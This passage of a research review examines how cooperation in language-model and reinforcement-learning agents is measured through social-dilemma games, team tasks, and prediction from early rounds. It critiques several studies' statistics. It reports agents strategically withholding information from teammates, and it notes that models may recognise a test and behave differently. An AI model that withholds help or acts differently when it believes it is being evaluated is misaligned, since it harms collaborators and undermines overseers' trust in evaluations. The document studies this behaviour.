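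Models with more parameters played somewhat closer to the group optimum. On a scale where 0 is the best outcome for the group and 1 is the Nash equilibrium, a tenfold increase in size moved a model by about 0.06. Asking models to think about what the other players believe and want ("theory of mind" prompting) moved them by 0.035. Rewording the standard prompt had almost no effect, but this was a much smaller change than the new stories, languages and personas that altered behaviour in other experiments.

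These results show little sign of a general cooperative tendency like the one in people. Some of the smallest models, including Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 1B, chose numbers close to 10 in several games. This made them look perfectly cooperative in the weakest-link game, very selfish in the common-pool game and far too generous in the collective-risk game. A preference for large numbers would explain all three results. Larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B distinguished between the games better, taking about half of what they could from the common pool and paying close to the fair share in the collective-risk game. Affonso also found no relationship between how much a model cooperates and how much it demands in bargaining.

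Correlations between the six games across the 41 models would test this directly, as researchers have done with people. Kumar and colleagues do not report these correlations. They treat each model's six averages as a "cooperative profile" and ask whether it predicts how well the model works in a team.

### From games to scientific reports

In the team task, copies of a model analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence on data preparation, modelling, evaluation and writing. The agents could run code, read one another's documents, send messages and ask an earlier team to redo its work. The datasets were synthetic, so the researchers knew which findings a correct report should include, such as a sudden change in an animal population or a faulty sensor.

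All the teams drew on one budget of between $0.50 and $10, which paid for the text they read and wrote. Kumar and colleagues ran 3,473 combinations of model, task, budget and other settings, with about five runs each. GPT-5.4 mini graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness. A second model's grades correlated strongly with these for quality (0.88) and completeness (0.83), but less so for accuracy (0.59).

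The researchers then estimated how the grades varied with the profile. An average over a limited number of games is an imprecise measurement, so they treated the observed average $\bar y_{ig}$ of model $i$ in game $g$ as a noisy reading of a true tendency $\theta_{ig}$:

$$\bar y_{ig} \sim \mathcal N(\theta_{ig},\, \mathrm{SE}_{ig}^2).$$

The less precise a reading is, the more the method pulls the estimate towards the average of all models. The grade $y_{ik}$ of model $i$ under conditions $k$ then depends on these tendencies:

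$$y_{ik} \sim \mathcal N(\alpha + \beta^{\top}\theta_i + \gamma^{\top}x_k + \delta^{\top}b_i,\; \tau^2).$$

Here $x_k$ stands for conditions such as the task and the budget. The controls for ability, $b_i$, are the model's size, whether it is a reasoning variant, and its scores on three benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), MMLU-Pro (knowledge) and MATH-500. The coefficients $\beta$ are the changes in the grade (on a scale from 0 to 1) when a game measure rises by one standard deviation and everything else stays the same.

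| | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weakest link: effort** | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| **Collective risk: payment** | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| **O-Ring: withdrawal** | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| **Common pool: amount taken** | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| **Common pool with sanctions: amount taken** | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| **Public goods: payment to group** | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

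All of these except the 0.043 have 95 per cent intervals that exclude zero. The profile therefore seems to be related to the grades, but cooperative play does not consistently go with better reports. More effort in the weakest-link game goes with reports that are more accurate but less complete and of lower quality. In every clear result on completeness outside the O-Ring game, more cooperative play goes with less complete reports: models that contributed more, or took less when sanctions were possible, covered less in their reports.

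O-Ring withdrawal is the only measure with a substantial effect in the same direction on all three grades. Players in this game withdraw units to invest in their own work. Kumar and colleagues treat withdrawing as giving up on the team when they conclude that models which "withdraw" from joint production perform worse. Withdrawing too little makes the team fail, and withdrawing more than 6 wastes resources, so a linear effect cannot show which mistake matters. The distance from 6 would be a better measure. A habit of choosing large numbers could also contribute to this result, since a model that ignores the rules of a game may also ignore instructions in a long project.

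The two largest coefficients, for the two common-pool games, have opposite signs. Kumar and colleagues take this to mean that what matters is whether a model restrains itself when others can punish it. That is possible, but the two games are nearly identical, and a model probably behaves similarly in both. When two predictors are strongly correlated, a regression can give them large opposite coefficients that partly cancel out, and neither coefficient is then reliable on its own.

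The researchers also estimated the tendencies and the effects together, so the report grades could influence the estimates of how cooperative the models were. To check this, they estimated the tendencies from the games alone. The O-Ring effects stayed fairly similar, at −0.022, −0.129 and −0.214. But the two common-pool coefficients for quality shrank to 0.418 and −0.261, and the share of variation in quality that the regression explained fell from 53 to 41 per cent.

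The low cost of the runs is another reason to doubt that the link is about sharing resources. According to the published token counts and prices, a run with the median model cost about 20 cents, and only two of the 41 models averaged more than the smallest budget, 50 cents. Most teams therefore had little need to save money for the others. This fits the finding that budget size had no detectable effect on any grade.

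### Shared families and general ability

The 3,473 combinations contain only 41 different profiles, because a model has the same profile in all its runs. The regression has to separate the effects of six game measures and five measures of ability using only those 41 profiles.

The equation for the grades also has no term for other differences between models or model families. After accounting for the listed factors, it treats two reports by the same model as independent, although other traits of the model may affect both. With an average of about 85 combinations per model, the correct intervals would be about three times as wide if a tenth of the unexplained variation were common to all of a model's runs. The weakest-link effect on accuracy would then be indistinguishable from zero, but the O-Ring effects would still be distinguishable from zero.

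Similarities between models from the same developer are a particular concern because 15 of the 41 models are versions of Qwen. Such models may share training data and methods that affect both how they play the games and how they write reports, without one causing the other. Kumar and colleagues did account for model family in their separate analysis of the games, and found that it mattered. They could test the link between games and reports by leaving out each developer in turn and predicting its models' grades from the other developers' models. The published figures instead show how well the regression fits the models used to build it.

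General ability is harder to rule out. The benchmarks cover instruction following, knowledge and mathematics, but none tests whether a model can use tools reliably over a long project, which is a large part of this task. Some of the scores also look doubtful. GPT-OSS 20B scored 30 on IFEval in the researchers' own test, against 54.5 for Gemma 3 1B, a far smaller model. The statistical method allows for error in the game measures but treats the benchmark scores as exact. If those scores are inaccurate, some of the effect of ability can be wrongly attributed to the game measures. There is also little data on the strongest models. Gemma 4 31B appears in only six combinations, while one of the small Granite models appears in 179.

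The researchers added the theory-of-mind prompt to the same model in both settings, which provides a small experiment on this question. The prompt made play in the games more cooperative, but it did not improve the accuracy or quality of the reports and raised their completeness by only 0.023. The change in the games was also small, so this is weak evidence against a causal link. It does suggest that a prompt that improves a team's score in the games may not make the team work better.

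Even a non-causal link could help screen models quickly. One round of all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one run of the science task. About 20 rounds were enough for a reliable profile, but they take about as long as three runs of the science task. The games save time only if one profile can replace tests in many different tasks, or if it predicts performance better than three direct trials would.

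### Predicting choices in new scenarios

A more direct test of a behavioural type is to observe a model in a few situations and predict its choices in others. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel did this with seven frontier models and over 200,000 decisions in game scenarios. They calibrated their method on 5 to 10 scenarios and then forecast behaviour that was not in the calibration data. The forecasts had an average $R^2$ of 0.51 and a best of 0.70.

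An $R^2$ of 0.51 means that the forecasts explained about half of the variance, but the typical error shrinks by less than half. If a model's cooperation rate varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the forecasts would typically be off by about 14 points. With an $R^2$ of 0.70, they would be off by about 11 points. Forecasts this accurate would help identify the kinds of situation in which a model is likely to defect, but they would be too imprecise to guarantee that it won't defect.

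The result is evidence that a model's responses follow a pattern that extends beyond the prompts already tried. It is weaker evidence that the pattern is specific to the individual model, because a forecast based only on which scenarios encourage cooperation in all seven models could also do well.

Za and colleagues also investigated why models cooperate with copies of themselves. Two copies that reason alike will probably make the same choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would then either both cooperate or both defect, so cooperation looks better even to a selfish player. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy. Their cooperation therefore seems to depend on the expected correlation rather than on the partner's identity.

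In self-play, where a model plays only against copies of itself, a high cooperation rate may partly reflect the expectation that the partner will think the same way. The rate could then be much lower with an unrelated partner, even though the model's way of deciding had not changed.

The models also reacted in opposite ways to the same instructions to be "rational", so an instruction that makes one model more cooperative may make another less cooperative.

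### When helping costs nothing

Most of these games involve some conflict or risk, which can explain a failure to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) used a game with neither. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and had two tasks at a time, each requiring four pieces. A public directory listed which agents held each piece. On its turn, an agent could ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks. Sending carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy.

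Agents earned revenue only from their own tasks, so helping another agent did not change their own earnings. But the prompt told them to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate. The best policy under that instruction was to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others asked for, and submit each task as soon as it was ready. A script that did this completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

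The researchers then automated part of the work to find out where the models went wrong. In one version, the system made all the requests and the model only answered them. In the other, the system answered every request and the model asked and submitted. The first three columns show completed tasks as a percentage of the script's total. The last column shows truthful replies as a percentage of requests in the normal version. This percentage can exceed 100 because agents sometimes sent information without being asked.

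| | Normal | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | Reply rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 108.1 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 87.7 |
| **o3-mini** | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 94.6 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 52.0 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 45.4 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 65.9 |
| **o3** | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 60.1 |
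| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 77.0 |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did badly in the normal version, but in different ways. With automatic replies, o3 completed almost as many tasks as the script, so it could ask for information and use it. It failed when it had to supply information to others. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually supplied the information but was poor at asking for it or at submitting tasks.

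Yadav and colleagues interpret a low score with automatic requests as a failure to cooperate, but this is doubtful for o3-mini. In the normal version, it answered 95 per cent of requests and completed half of the possible tasks, but its score fell to 17 per cent when the system made the requests. If the automatic version measured the same willingness to help, better requests should not have lowered the score so much. The number of messages may have been a problem, since the script exchanged about 1,570 per game and o3-mini's agents only about 450. A model may answer a few requests reliably but lose track when it gets many, which would be a limit on its capability rather than its willingness.

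The agents' written reasoning provides some evidence of deliberate withholding. Yadav and colleagues analysed 8,807 private notes that agents wrote before acting, and found that weak-performing models failed to cooperate because of explicit strategic choices, not misunderstanding. They acknowledge that such notes may be justifications for a choice rather than its cause.

Paying the sender a small bonus for each truthful reply also improved the results of models that had withheld information, so these models were able to send it. The bonus gives an agent that cares only about its own earnings a new reason to help. An agent that wanted to beat the others would have less reason to respond to the bonus, because it would still be helping a rival. The improvement therefore fits indifference somewhat better than spite, although the bonus may also have worked by drawing attention to sending. Willing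 but inefficient models gained more from explicit instructions about when to ask, send and submit, which roughly doubled their performance.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment does not show that more capable models cooperate less. The correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16, but with only eight models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

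The experiment does show that a social dilemma can miss a failure that matters in practice. A model that cooperates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because it expects something in return may not help a colleague who has nothing to offer back. Much ordinary teamwork, such as passing on a document or answering a question, brings no such return.

### Measuring properties instead of outcomes

Cecilia Tilli argues in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that experiments with toy dilemmas cannot provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. One reason is that the games are too simple, but making them more realistic makes it hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Language models' behaviour also changes with the story around a game, and their training data probably includes discussions of the famous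 games.

Tilli's most important objection is that an agent that is bad at pursuing goals may seem cooperative only because it failed to notice an opportunity to exploit its partner. A later version might notice, so the earlier result would give false reassurance. She adds that models may recognise an artificial game as a test and behave differently.

Her alternative is to study separate properties of agents. Researchers would first find out how a property affects the outcome when agents interact, and then measure how strongly a particular agent has it. Her list covers motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitments, norms, and strategic ability. It includes whether an agent will accept a loss to benefit others, whether it prefers to end up ahead of them, whether it keeps promises, and how easily others can exploit it. Several different tasks can test the same property,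 which makes it easier to rule out effects of wording or reasoning ability.

Some of the evidence for the competence objection is becoming dated. Tilli cites a 2024 paper for the claim that language models are not very strategic, but the recent models in *CoopEval* defected in single-round games and cooperated much more when the rules rewarded it. However, the models that contributed in the collective-risk game even when the risk was zero are the kind of case she warns about.

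The predictive studies weaken the broadest version of Tilli's argument. Za and colleagues could forecast part of a model's behaviour in new scenarios, so sensitivity to context does not make games useless. But those scenarios were still game-theoretic, and Tilli's main concern is the step from such scenarios to real deployments. Kumar and colleagues attempted a step of this kind and found that the games contain some information about teamwork. That information does not consistently indicate cooperativeness, so their results also illustrate her claim that researchers need to know why an agent made its choices.

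The zero-cost experiment is closer to what she proposes, because it tries to measure willingness to share information separately from the ability to use it. The odd result for o3-mini shows that it is hard to isolate a property even in a very simple environment. Using an automated partner removes a source of error, but it also changes the situation.

Tilli acknowledges that the approach could depend heavily on how researchers define the properties, and that they might omit an important one. She would therefore keep simulated dilemmas as tests of specific predictions. For instance, researchers could measure how readily several models share information when they lose nothing by doing so, and then predict which models will leave enough of a shared budget for their teammates. They could test the predictions by running the team task with a budget small enough that one model's spending could leave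 its teammates short.

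## Whether early rounds predict later behaviour

Testers would like to learn an agent's type from a short trial, and how much a few rounds reveal depends on which types are possible. Suppose there are two. Steady agents cooperate in each round with probability 0.9, and erratic agents with probability 0.5. A steady agent cooperates in all of its first five rounds with probability $0.9^5 = 0.59$, and an erratic one with probability $0.5^5 = 0.03$. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from before the trial by the ratio of these two numbers:

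$$\frac{P(\text{steady}\mid\text{five C})}{P(\text{erratic}\mid\text{five C})} = \frac{P(\text{steady})}{P(\text{erratic})}\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{5}.$$

The last factor, 18.9, means that if the two types are equally common, five cooperative rounds favour the steady type by about 19 to 1. Four cooperative rounds and one defection favour it by only 2.1 to 1. If only one agent in twenty is steady, five cooperative rounds bring the odds only to about even.

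The calculation treats the rounds as independent. If every agent chose a move in round one and then repeated it, the other four rounds would add no information, and the odds would be 1.8 to 1. Han and colleagues found that an agent's own last move mattered more than its partner's in all five of their main models, so five rounds from a language model may be much less informative than five independent ones.

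Suppose the two types behave identically for nine rounds and differ only in the tenth. The first nine rounds leave the odds unchanged, so after round nine the tester knows no more about the agent's type than before round one. Two models in Affonso's experiment came close to this. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about equally often in round nine, but in round ten Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated, while Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often as before. The two models differed somewhat earlier in the game, but nothing in those differences suggested that Gemini 3 Pro would stop cooperating in the last round.

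To learn how a model behaves in the last round, a tester has to observe a last round, because more early rounds would not show it. The tester can either play the game to its end or give the model a written history of nine rounds and announce that the tenth is the last. Any behaviour that appears only in a special situation, such as a first chance to cheat without being caught, also has to be observed in that situation.

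### Steady averages can hide constant switching

Even when the informative situations occur early, a tester who records only the average can miss the pattern. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, measured how often agents change their action from one round to the next. They had 19,200 pairs of agents play ten rounds each, without telling the agents how long the game would last. Both agents in a pair were copies of the same model, which was one of four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

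The pairs played one of four games with two actions, A and B. Three were the prisoner's dilemma (where A means cooperating), the stag hunt and Snowdrift (also called Chicken). The fourth, Harmony, has no dilemma, because A is better for each player whatever the other does and also better for the pair. Both players get 5 points if both choose A and 0 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 3 and the other gets 1.

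The switching rate $S$ is the share of rounds, from the second onwards, in which an agent changes its action. If $p$ is the share of rounds in which the agent chooses A, and $r$ is the correlation between its actions in adjacent rounds, then

$$S = 2p(1-p)(1-r).$$

Over a long game, an agent switches from A to B as often as from B to A. The probability of choosing A twice in a row is $p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$. Subtracting this from $p$ gives the probability of A followed by B, which is $p(1-p)(1-r)$. Doubling that to include switches from B to A gives $S$.

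An agent that tosses a coin every round has $p = 0.5$ and $r = 0$, so it switches half the time. No agent with independent choices can switch more often than that, because $2p(1-p)$ is never above one half. If an agent switches more than half the time, $r$ must be negative, so the agent tends to do the opposite of what it just did.

Qwen 2.5 7B, playing Harmony, chose A in 50.1 per cent of rounds and switched in 99.8 per cent of them. An agent choosing between A and B with equal probability would have about the same average, but here $r$ is almost $-1$. If half of the agents start with A and half with B, even the population's round-by-round average would stay at 50 per cent while every agent switched every round.

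By alternating, the Qwen agents earned 2.37 points per round, whereas two agents that always chose A would each earn 5. Reciprocity doesn't explain the alternation. Two tit-for-tat players who open with the same move never switch, and two who open with different moves keep making different moves. But in 434 of the 591 Harmony pairs in which both Qwen agents alternated throughout, the two switched together, from AA to BB and back. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may simply avoid repeating their last answer. To test this, researchers would have to vary how the prompt presents the earlier rounds.

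### Messages made the agents steadier

In half of the games, each agent sent its partner a one-sentence message before every round. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they were not binding and did not affect the payoffs. Averaged over all models, games and stories, switching fell from 63.8 per cent without messages to 18.9 per cent with them. The table gives the results for the prisoner's dilemma, with $r$ calculated from the two published rates.

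| | Cooperation, no messages | Switching | $r$ | Cooperation, with messages | Switching | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Granite 3.3 8B** | 48% | 95% | −0.91 | 76% | 24% | 0.36 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 44% | 85% | −0.73 | 91% | 13% | 0.24 |
| **Falcon 3 7B** | 70% | 52% | −0.26 | 80% | 36% | −0.10 |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 72% | 44% | −0.09 | 82% | 22% | 0.26 |

Part of the fall in switching comes from the rise in cooperation. An agent that cooperated at random in 91 per cent of rounds would switch in only 17 per cent, so Qwen, at 13 per cent, is only slightly steadier than chance. The clear effect of the messages was to remove the alternation.

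The overall average also depends heavily on two models, Qwen and Granite. Across all four games, both switched in more than 90 per cent of rounds when there were no messages, and messages cut this by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite. The reductions were 15 points for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. Messages reduced switching significantly in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and increased it in five, all of which used stories about social life or teams.

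Some of the added steadiness had nothing to do with agents making promises and keeping them. To test this, the researchers replayed recorded games, changed only the latest message, and calculated from the model's action probabilities how often it would switch. The partner's real message reduced Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. A few irrelevant sentences about the colour of the sky and similar facts reduced it by 7.4 points, and for Falcon these sentences reduced switching as much as the real message did. When the irrelevant text appeared as a message from the partner, Qwen's expected switching rose by 8.2 points. Both the content of the message and its apparent source therefore affected Qwen's switching.

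Lorè and colleagues also found a direction in Qwen's internal activity that distinguished messages about mutual benefit from messages about self-interest. When they removed it at one late layer during play, switching rose from 6 to 70 per cent. The model's confidence in each choice stayed high, so it had gone back to alternating rather than choosing at random. They did not remove a random direction for comparison, so removing other directions might have a similar effect.

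Steadiness and predictability are different properties, as three simple forecasts of Qwen's next action in Harmony show:

| Forecast for the next round | Correct, no messages | Correct, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Always A** | 50% | 94% |
| **Same as the last round** | 0.2% | 91% |
| **Opposite of the last round** | 99.8% | 9% |

Without messages, Qwen's play is extremely unsteady, but it alternates between moves so regularly that a tester who notices the pattern can predict it almost perfectly. When the agents can exchange messages, predicting Qwen's next move from its last one is slightly less accurate than guessing A every time. Early rounds can therefore be very informative or nearly useless for predicting the same model's later behaviour, depending on whether the agents can talk.

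None of these models is large or trained for extended reasoning, and larger models may not alternate to this extent. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, did not, and it nearly always returned a partner's cooperation.

### How quickly agents judge their partners

Like a tester, an agent in a repeated game must work out from a few rounds what its partner is like. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt against scripted partners. Each partner had a fixed probability of choosing the cooperative action and another of carrying out its choice successfully. These probabilities were 0 or 1 in the easier version and 0.15 or 0.85 in the noisy version.

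After every round, the agent rated its partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits, such as trustworthiness and reliability, and gave evidence for each rating. The researchers added this profile to the agent's next prompt. Agents in the comparison group saw the same history and reasoned about it, but wrote no profile. In each round, the researchers also asked all agents whether the partner was cooperative. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of "cooperative" verdicts that were right with the share of cooperative partners that the agent recognised.

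| | No profile | Updated every round | Frozen, from the same game | Frozen, from the other game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| **Stag hunt** | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

Profiles clearly helped, but the agents without them were a weak baseline. Half of the partners were cooperative, so an agent that always answered "cooperative" would have an F1 of 0.67 if the score pools all partners. Agents without a profile scored lower than that, and so did agents that used a profile from the prisoner's dilemma in the stag hunt.

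In the stag hunt, agents with profiles were already earning more than the others after about five rounds, but the profiles often took about 25 rounds to settle. The model was slow to extract information that was available early in the partners' moves. Even in the noisy version, classifying a partner by the majority of its first five moves would be correct 97 per cent of the time.

For the two columns of frozen profiles, an agent played one game against a partner, kept only the finished profile, and then played another game without updating it. Abdurahman and colleagues say the results suggest that agents could store such profiles and reuse them in later tasks. The experiment shows that the model can apply an old profile to a new game, at least from the stag hunt to the prisoner's dilemma. But the researchers had programmed the partner to cooperate with the same probability in both games,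 so the experiment cannot show that the partner's trait carries over. Real language models vary much more from game to game, so a profile from one game could mislead an agent in the next.

A profile also makes an agent slower to detect a change in its partner. In another experiment, the partner's character switched halfway through, for example from cooperative to uncooperative. Agents with profiles often kept proposing joint plans for several rounds, citing evidence from before the switch. In the stag hunt, they were no better than agents without profiles at judging whether the changed partner was cooperative, and worse at judging whether it was competent.

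The researchers also tested profiles in Werewolf, a game in which a few players secretly work against the rest, with language models as the partners. On the seven-point scale, agents rated the honest villagers only 0.75 points higher on trustworthiness than the werewolves. The gap was wider in games the villagers won. Profiles written by GPT-4o mini were vaguer and mostly positive about everyone, and they helped less than those written by Qwen.

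### Committing too early

The opposite error is to judge too soon. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, gave an agent 50 simple arithmetic questions and required it to pass each one to one of two peers. The peers answered correctly with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. The agent did not know these numbers, but before each choice it saw how often it had asked each peer and how often each had been right. The prompt also included a reminder that a peer with few attempts might deserve another try.

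Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each did this 30 times. In most runs, the agent committed to one peer within a few rounds and stayed with it almost to the end. Sometimes this was the worse peer. The same thing happened when both peers were right half the time, so that there was nothing to find out. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two but still often settled on one peer with little testing. (All three models are old by now, and newer ones may explore more.)

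Bad luck in the first two questions can cause a permanent mistake. Suppose an agent tries each peer once and from then on always picks the one with the better record. With probability $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, the better peer gets its question wrong and the worse peer gets its question right. The better peer's record is then 0 per cent, and the worse peer's record can never fall that low because it has one correct answer. So in one run out of five, the agent never asks the better peer again.

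A standard remedy is to add a bonus for uncertainty. The method that Choi and colleagues used for comparison, called UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the peer with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the share of questions that peer $i$ has answered correctly, $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has asked it, and $t$ is the round. Suppose that after ten rounds one peer has answered six of nine questions correctly, and the other has failed at its only one. The first scores $0.67 + 0.51 = 1.17$ and the second $0 + 1.52 = 1.52$, so the method gives the unlucky peer another chance.

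In a further test with Qwen 2.5 7B, one peer was right with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4. By the end, the agent was mostly choosing the worse peer in 50 per cent of runs, no better than if it had picked a peer at random at the start and stayed with it. The share fell to 23.3 per cent when the prompt included the UCB formula, and to zero when a calculator worked out the scores and the model only had to choose. The model could therefore follow a good exploration rule, but it did not come up with one and made mistakes when calculating the scores itself.

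This experiment measured trust in a peer's competence, and the peers were not players with their own interests. Early judgements could do more harm in a social dilemma, because the partner reacts to the agent's moves. An agent that wrongly decides its partner is selfish will defect, and a reciprocating partner will then defect too, which seems to confirm the judgement.

### A type or a path

In these delegation runs, the agent had no preference between the peers at the start, and its consistency within a run came from what happened in the first few rounds. A tester who watched a run from round 10 could predict the agent's next 40 choices almost perfectly, but another run of the same model with the same prompt might show an equally consistent preference for the other peer.

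Cooperation games can produce the same illusion. Suppose four identical agents, with the conditional rates that Affonso measured for Opus 4.6, play in two pairs. By chance, both agents in one pair cooperate in round one, and both agents in the other defect. In round ten, the expected cooperation rate is 59 per cent in the first pair and 26 per cent in the second. Round one therefore predicts round ten quite well, even though the agents are identical. By round 50, the expected rate is about 38 per cent in both pairs, so round one no longer predicts cooperation.

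A correlation between early and late rounds is not enough to establish a behavioural type. Researchers can test for one by starting new games and checking whether the pattern returns. If it returns in most of them, it belongs to the model and its prompt, but if it changes from one game to the next, it came from events during play. By this standard, the alternation that Lorè and colleagues found is close to a type, because 91.5 per cent of 4,800 Qwen agents without messages switched in every round. The commitments in the delegation study mostly came from events during play. The tendency to commit early recurs from run to run and could count as a type, but the choice of peer changes.

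Researchers could also swap histories between agents, which is easy with language models but impossible with people. They would give one agent the record of another agent's game and ask for its next move. If the move depends on the record rather than on which agent is playing, the behaviour comes from the history of play.

With people, economists have to infer the role of chance from models of learning. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024), in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, studied experiments in which people played many repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner and an unknown last round. In their model, everyone follows the same rule. Experience changes only the probability of cooperating in the first round of the next game:

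$$P(\text{cooperate}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta\Delta+e_i)}}, \qquad e_i \leftarrow e_i + \lambda\,a_i V_i.$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how favourable the game is to cooperation, and $e_i$ is the person's accumulated experience, which starts at zero. After each game, $e_i$ changes by $\lambda a_i V_i$, where $\lambda$ is the learning strength, $V_i$ is the total payoff, and $a_i$ is $1$ if the person opened with cooperation and $-1$ if they opened with defection. A positive payoff therefore raises $e_i$ if the person opened with cooperation and lowers it if they opened with defection.

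Suppose two people each start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, and $\lambda$ is 0.2 (an illustrative value). One happens to cooperate, meets a cooperative partner and earns 1 point in each of seven rounds. The other happens to defect, earns 2 points from a cooperative partner in round one and nothing afterwards. In the first round of their next games, the first person will cooperate with probability 0.80 and the second with probability 0.40. Their new partners will respond to these moves, so the gap can grow.

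Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder argue that researchers who ignore this process may overestimate how different people were at the outset. Their model can explain why a sizeable number of people always defect even in games that strongly favour cooperation. In simulations where every player had the same rule, whole groups also diverged. At intermediate values of $\Delta$, cooperation after 10,000 games ranged from 0 to 79 per cent across the middle 90 per cent of sessions. Researchers who study only a few groups could easily mistake such chance differences for an effect of the game.

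A language model normally does not retain the history of play after a game ends, but an agent with persistent memory does. Two copies of the same model could then develop different habits, and testing a fresh copy would not reveal the habits of one that had been running for weeks.

### Forecasts tested on new games

To test whether early rounds predict later behaviour, researchers have to make forecasts from those rounds and check them on games they did not use to build the forecasting method. The forecasts should also beat a simple guess from the base rate, since always predicting cooperation is 90 per cent accurate for an agent that cooperates 90 per cent of the time.

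In *Predicting Human Cooperation*, Nay and Vorobeychik (2016) predicted people's choices in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They combined 168,386 decisions from 30 versions of the game, which differed in payoffs, length and other features. For each version in turn, they fitted a statistical model to the other 29 and used it to predict the choices in the one left out. To predict any choice after the first round, the model used the features of the game, the round number and what both players had done in the previous round. Its predictions were right 86 per cent of the time on average.

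The published cooperation rates give a rough baseline. Someone who always predicted the more common action in each version would be right in about 69 per cent of cases, counting all versions equally. The statistical model made fewer than half as many errors, although it had no information about which action was more common in the version it was predicting.

Predicting the next move from the last one is much easier than predicting round 50 from round five. People mostly repeat their last move after both players have cooperated or both have defected. In the data that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder collected, only about 14 per cent of moves followed a round in which the players had acted differently. A forecast of "the same as last time" would therefore often be right, and it is harder to beat than the base rate.

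Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder made longer forecasts, using data from 161 laboratory sessions with 2,612 people. They predicted how much a group would cooperate over a whole session without using any of that group's choices. Their learning model did at least as well as more complicated machine-learning methods. They also fitted the model to the first halves of some sessions and used it to predict the second halves of others. In this test it did significantly better than the alternatives, which included regression and decision trees.

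These forecasts are for groups. The method uses early rounds to estimate how people generally adapt, and does not identify individual cooperators. Allowing for different types of people did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but people may still differ, since individual differences can cancel out in a group's average.

Za and colleagues' method predicts AI agents' choices in new scenarios, which is different from predicting later rounds of the same game. Abdurahman and colleagues' frozen profiles are closer to predicting later rounds, but their partners were scripts whose character was fixed in advance.

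A direct test would use the first five rounds of many games between language models to predict rounds six to ten, and the last round separately, in games with payoffs and partners that the forecasting method had not seen. It should compare the forecasts with the model's average in each round, with a repeat of its previous move and, given what Qwen did, with the opposite of that move. If forecasts from the first five rounds beat the model's average within the same game but not after a restart with a new partner, those rounds would reflect the state of that game rather than the agent's type.

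## Trained agents tested with unfamiliar partners and in populations

Many of the cooperation rates so far come from self-play, and researchers often test reinforcement learners with their training partners. Both practices can overstate how cooperative an agent is, because partners with the same training may share conventions that strangers lack.

Suppose two players who meet earn points only if they have chosen the same colour. During training, one group might settle on red and another on blue. Each group would coordinate perfectly in self-play, but a mixed pair would earn nothing, even though both players are willing to cooperate.

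*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) tested agents in a game of this kind. Agents trained with OPRE, a learning method designed for several players, earned an average of 4.5 points with their training partners. When one of them joined seven strangers who all preferred the same colour, it earned about 1 point, although agents trained specifically with those strangers earned more than 3.

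### How Melting Pot works

Melting Pot is a set of tests for reinforcement learners, built from four parts:

- The *substrate* is the game environment, including its map, rules and rewards. There are 21 substrates, for two to sixteen players.
- The *focal population* is the group of agents under test. They can train in the substrate without limit, and in the published experiments each trained for a billion steps.
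- The *background population* is a separate group of agents that the focal agents never meet in training. The researchers gave many of them special rewards to produce a particular behaviour, such as cooperating until a partner defects.
- A *scenario* combines a substrate with a background population. There are about 85 scenarios, and the focal agents can't update their networks during a test.

According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), agents have unlimited access to the substrate in training because the test is meant to isolate the effect of unfamiliar partners.

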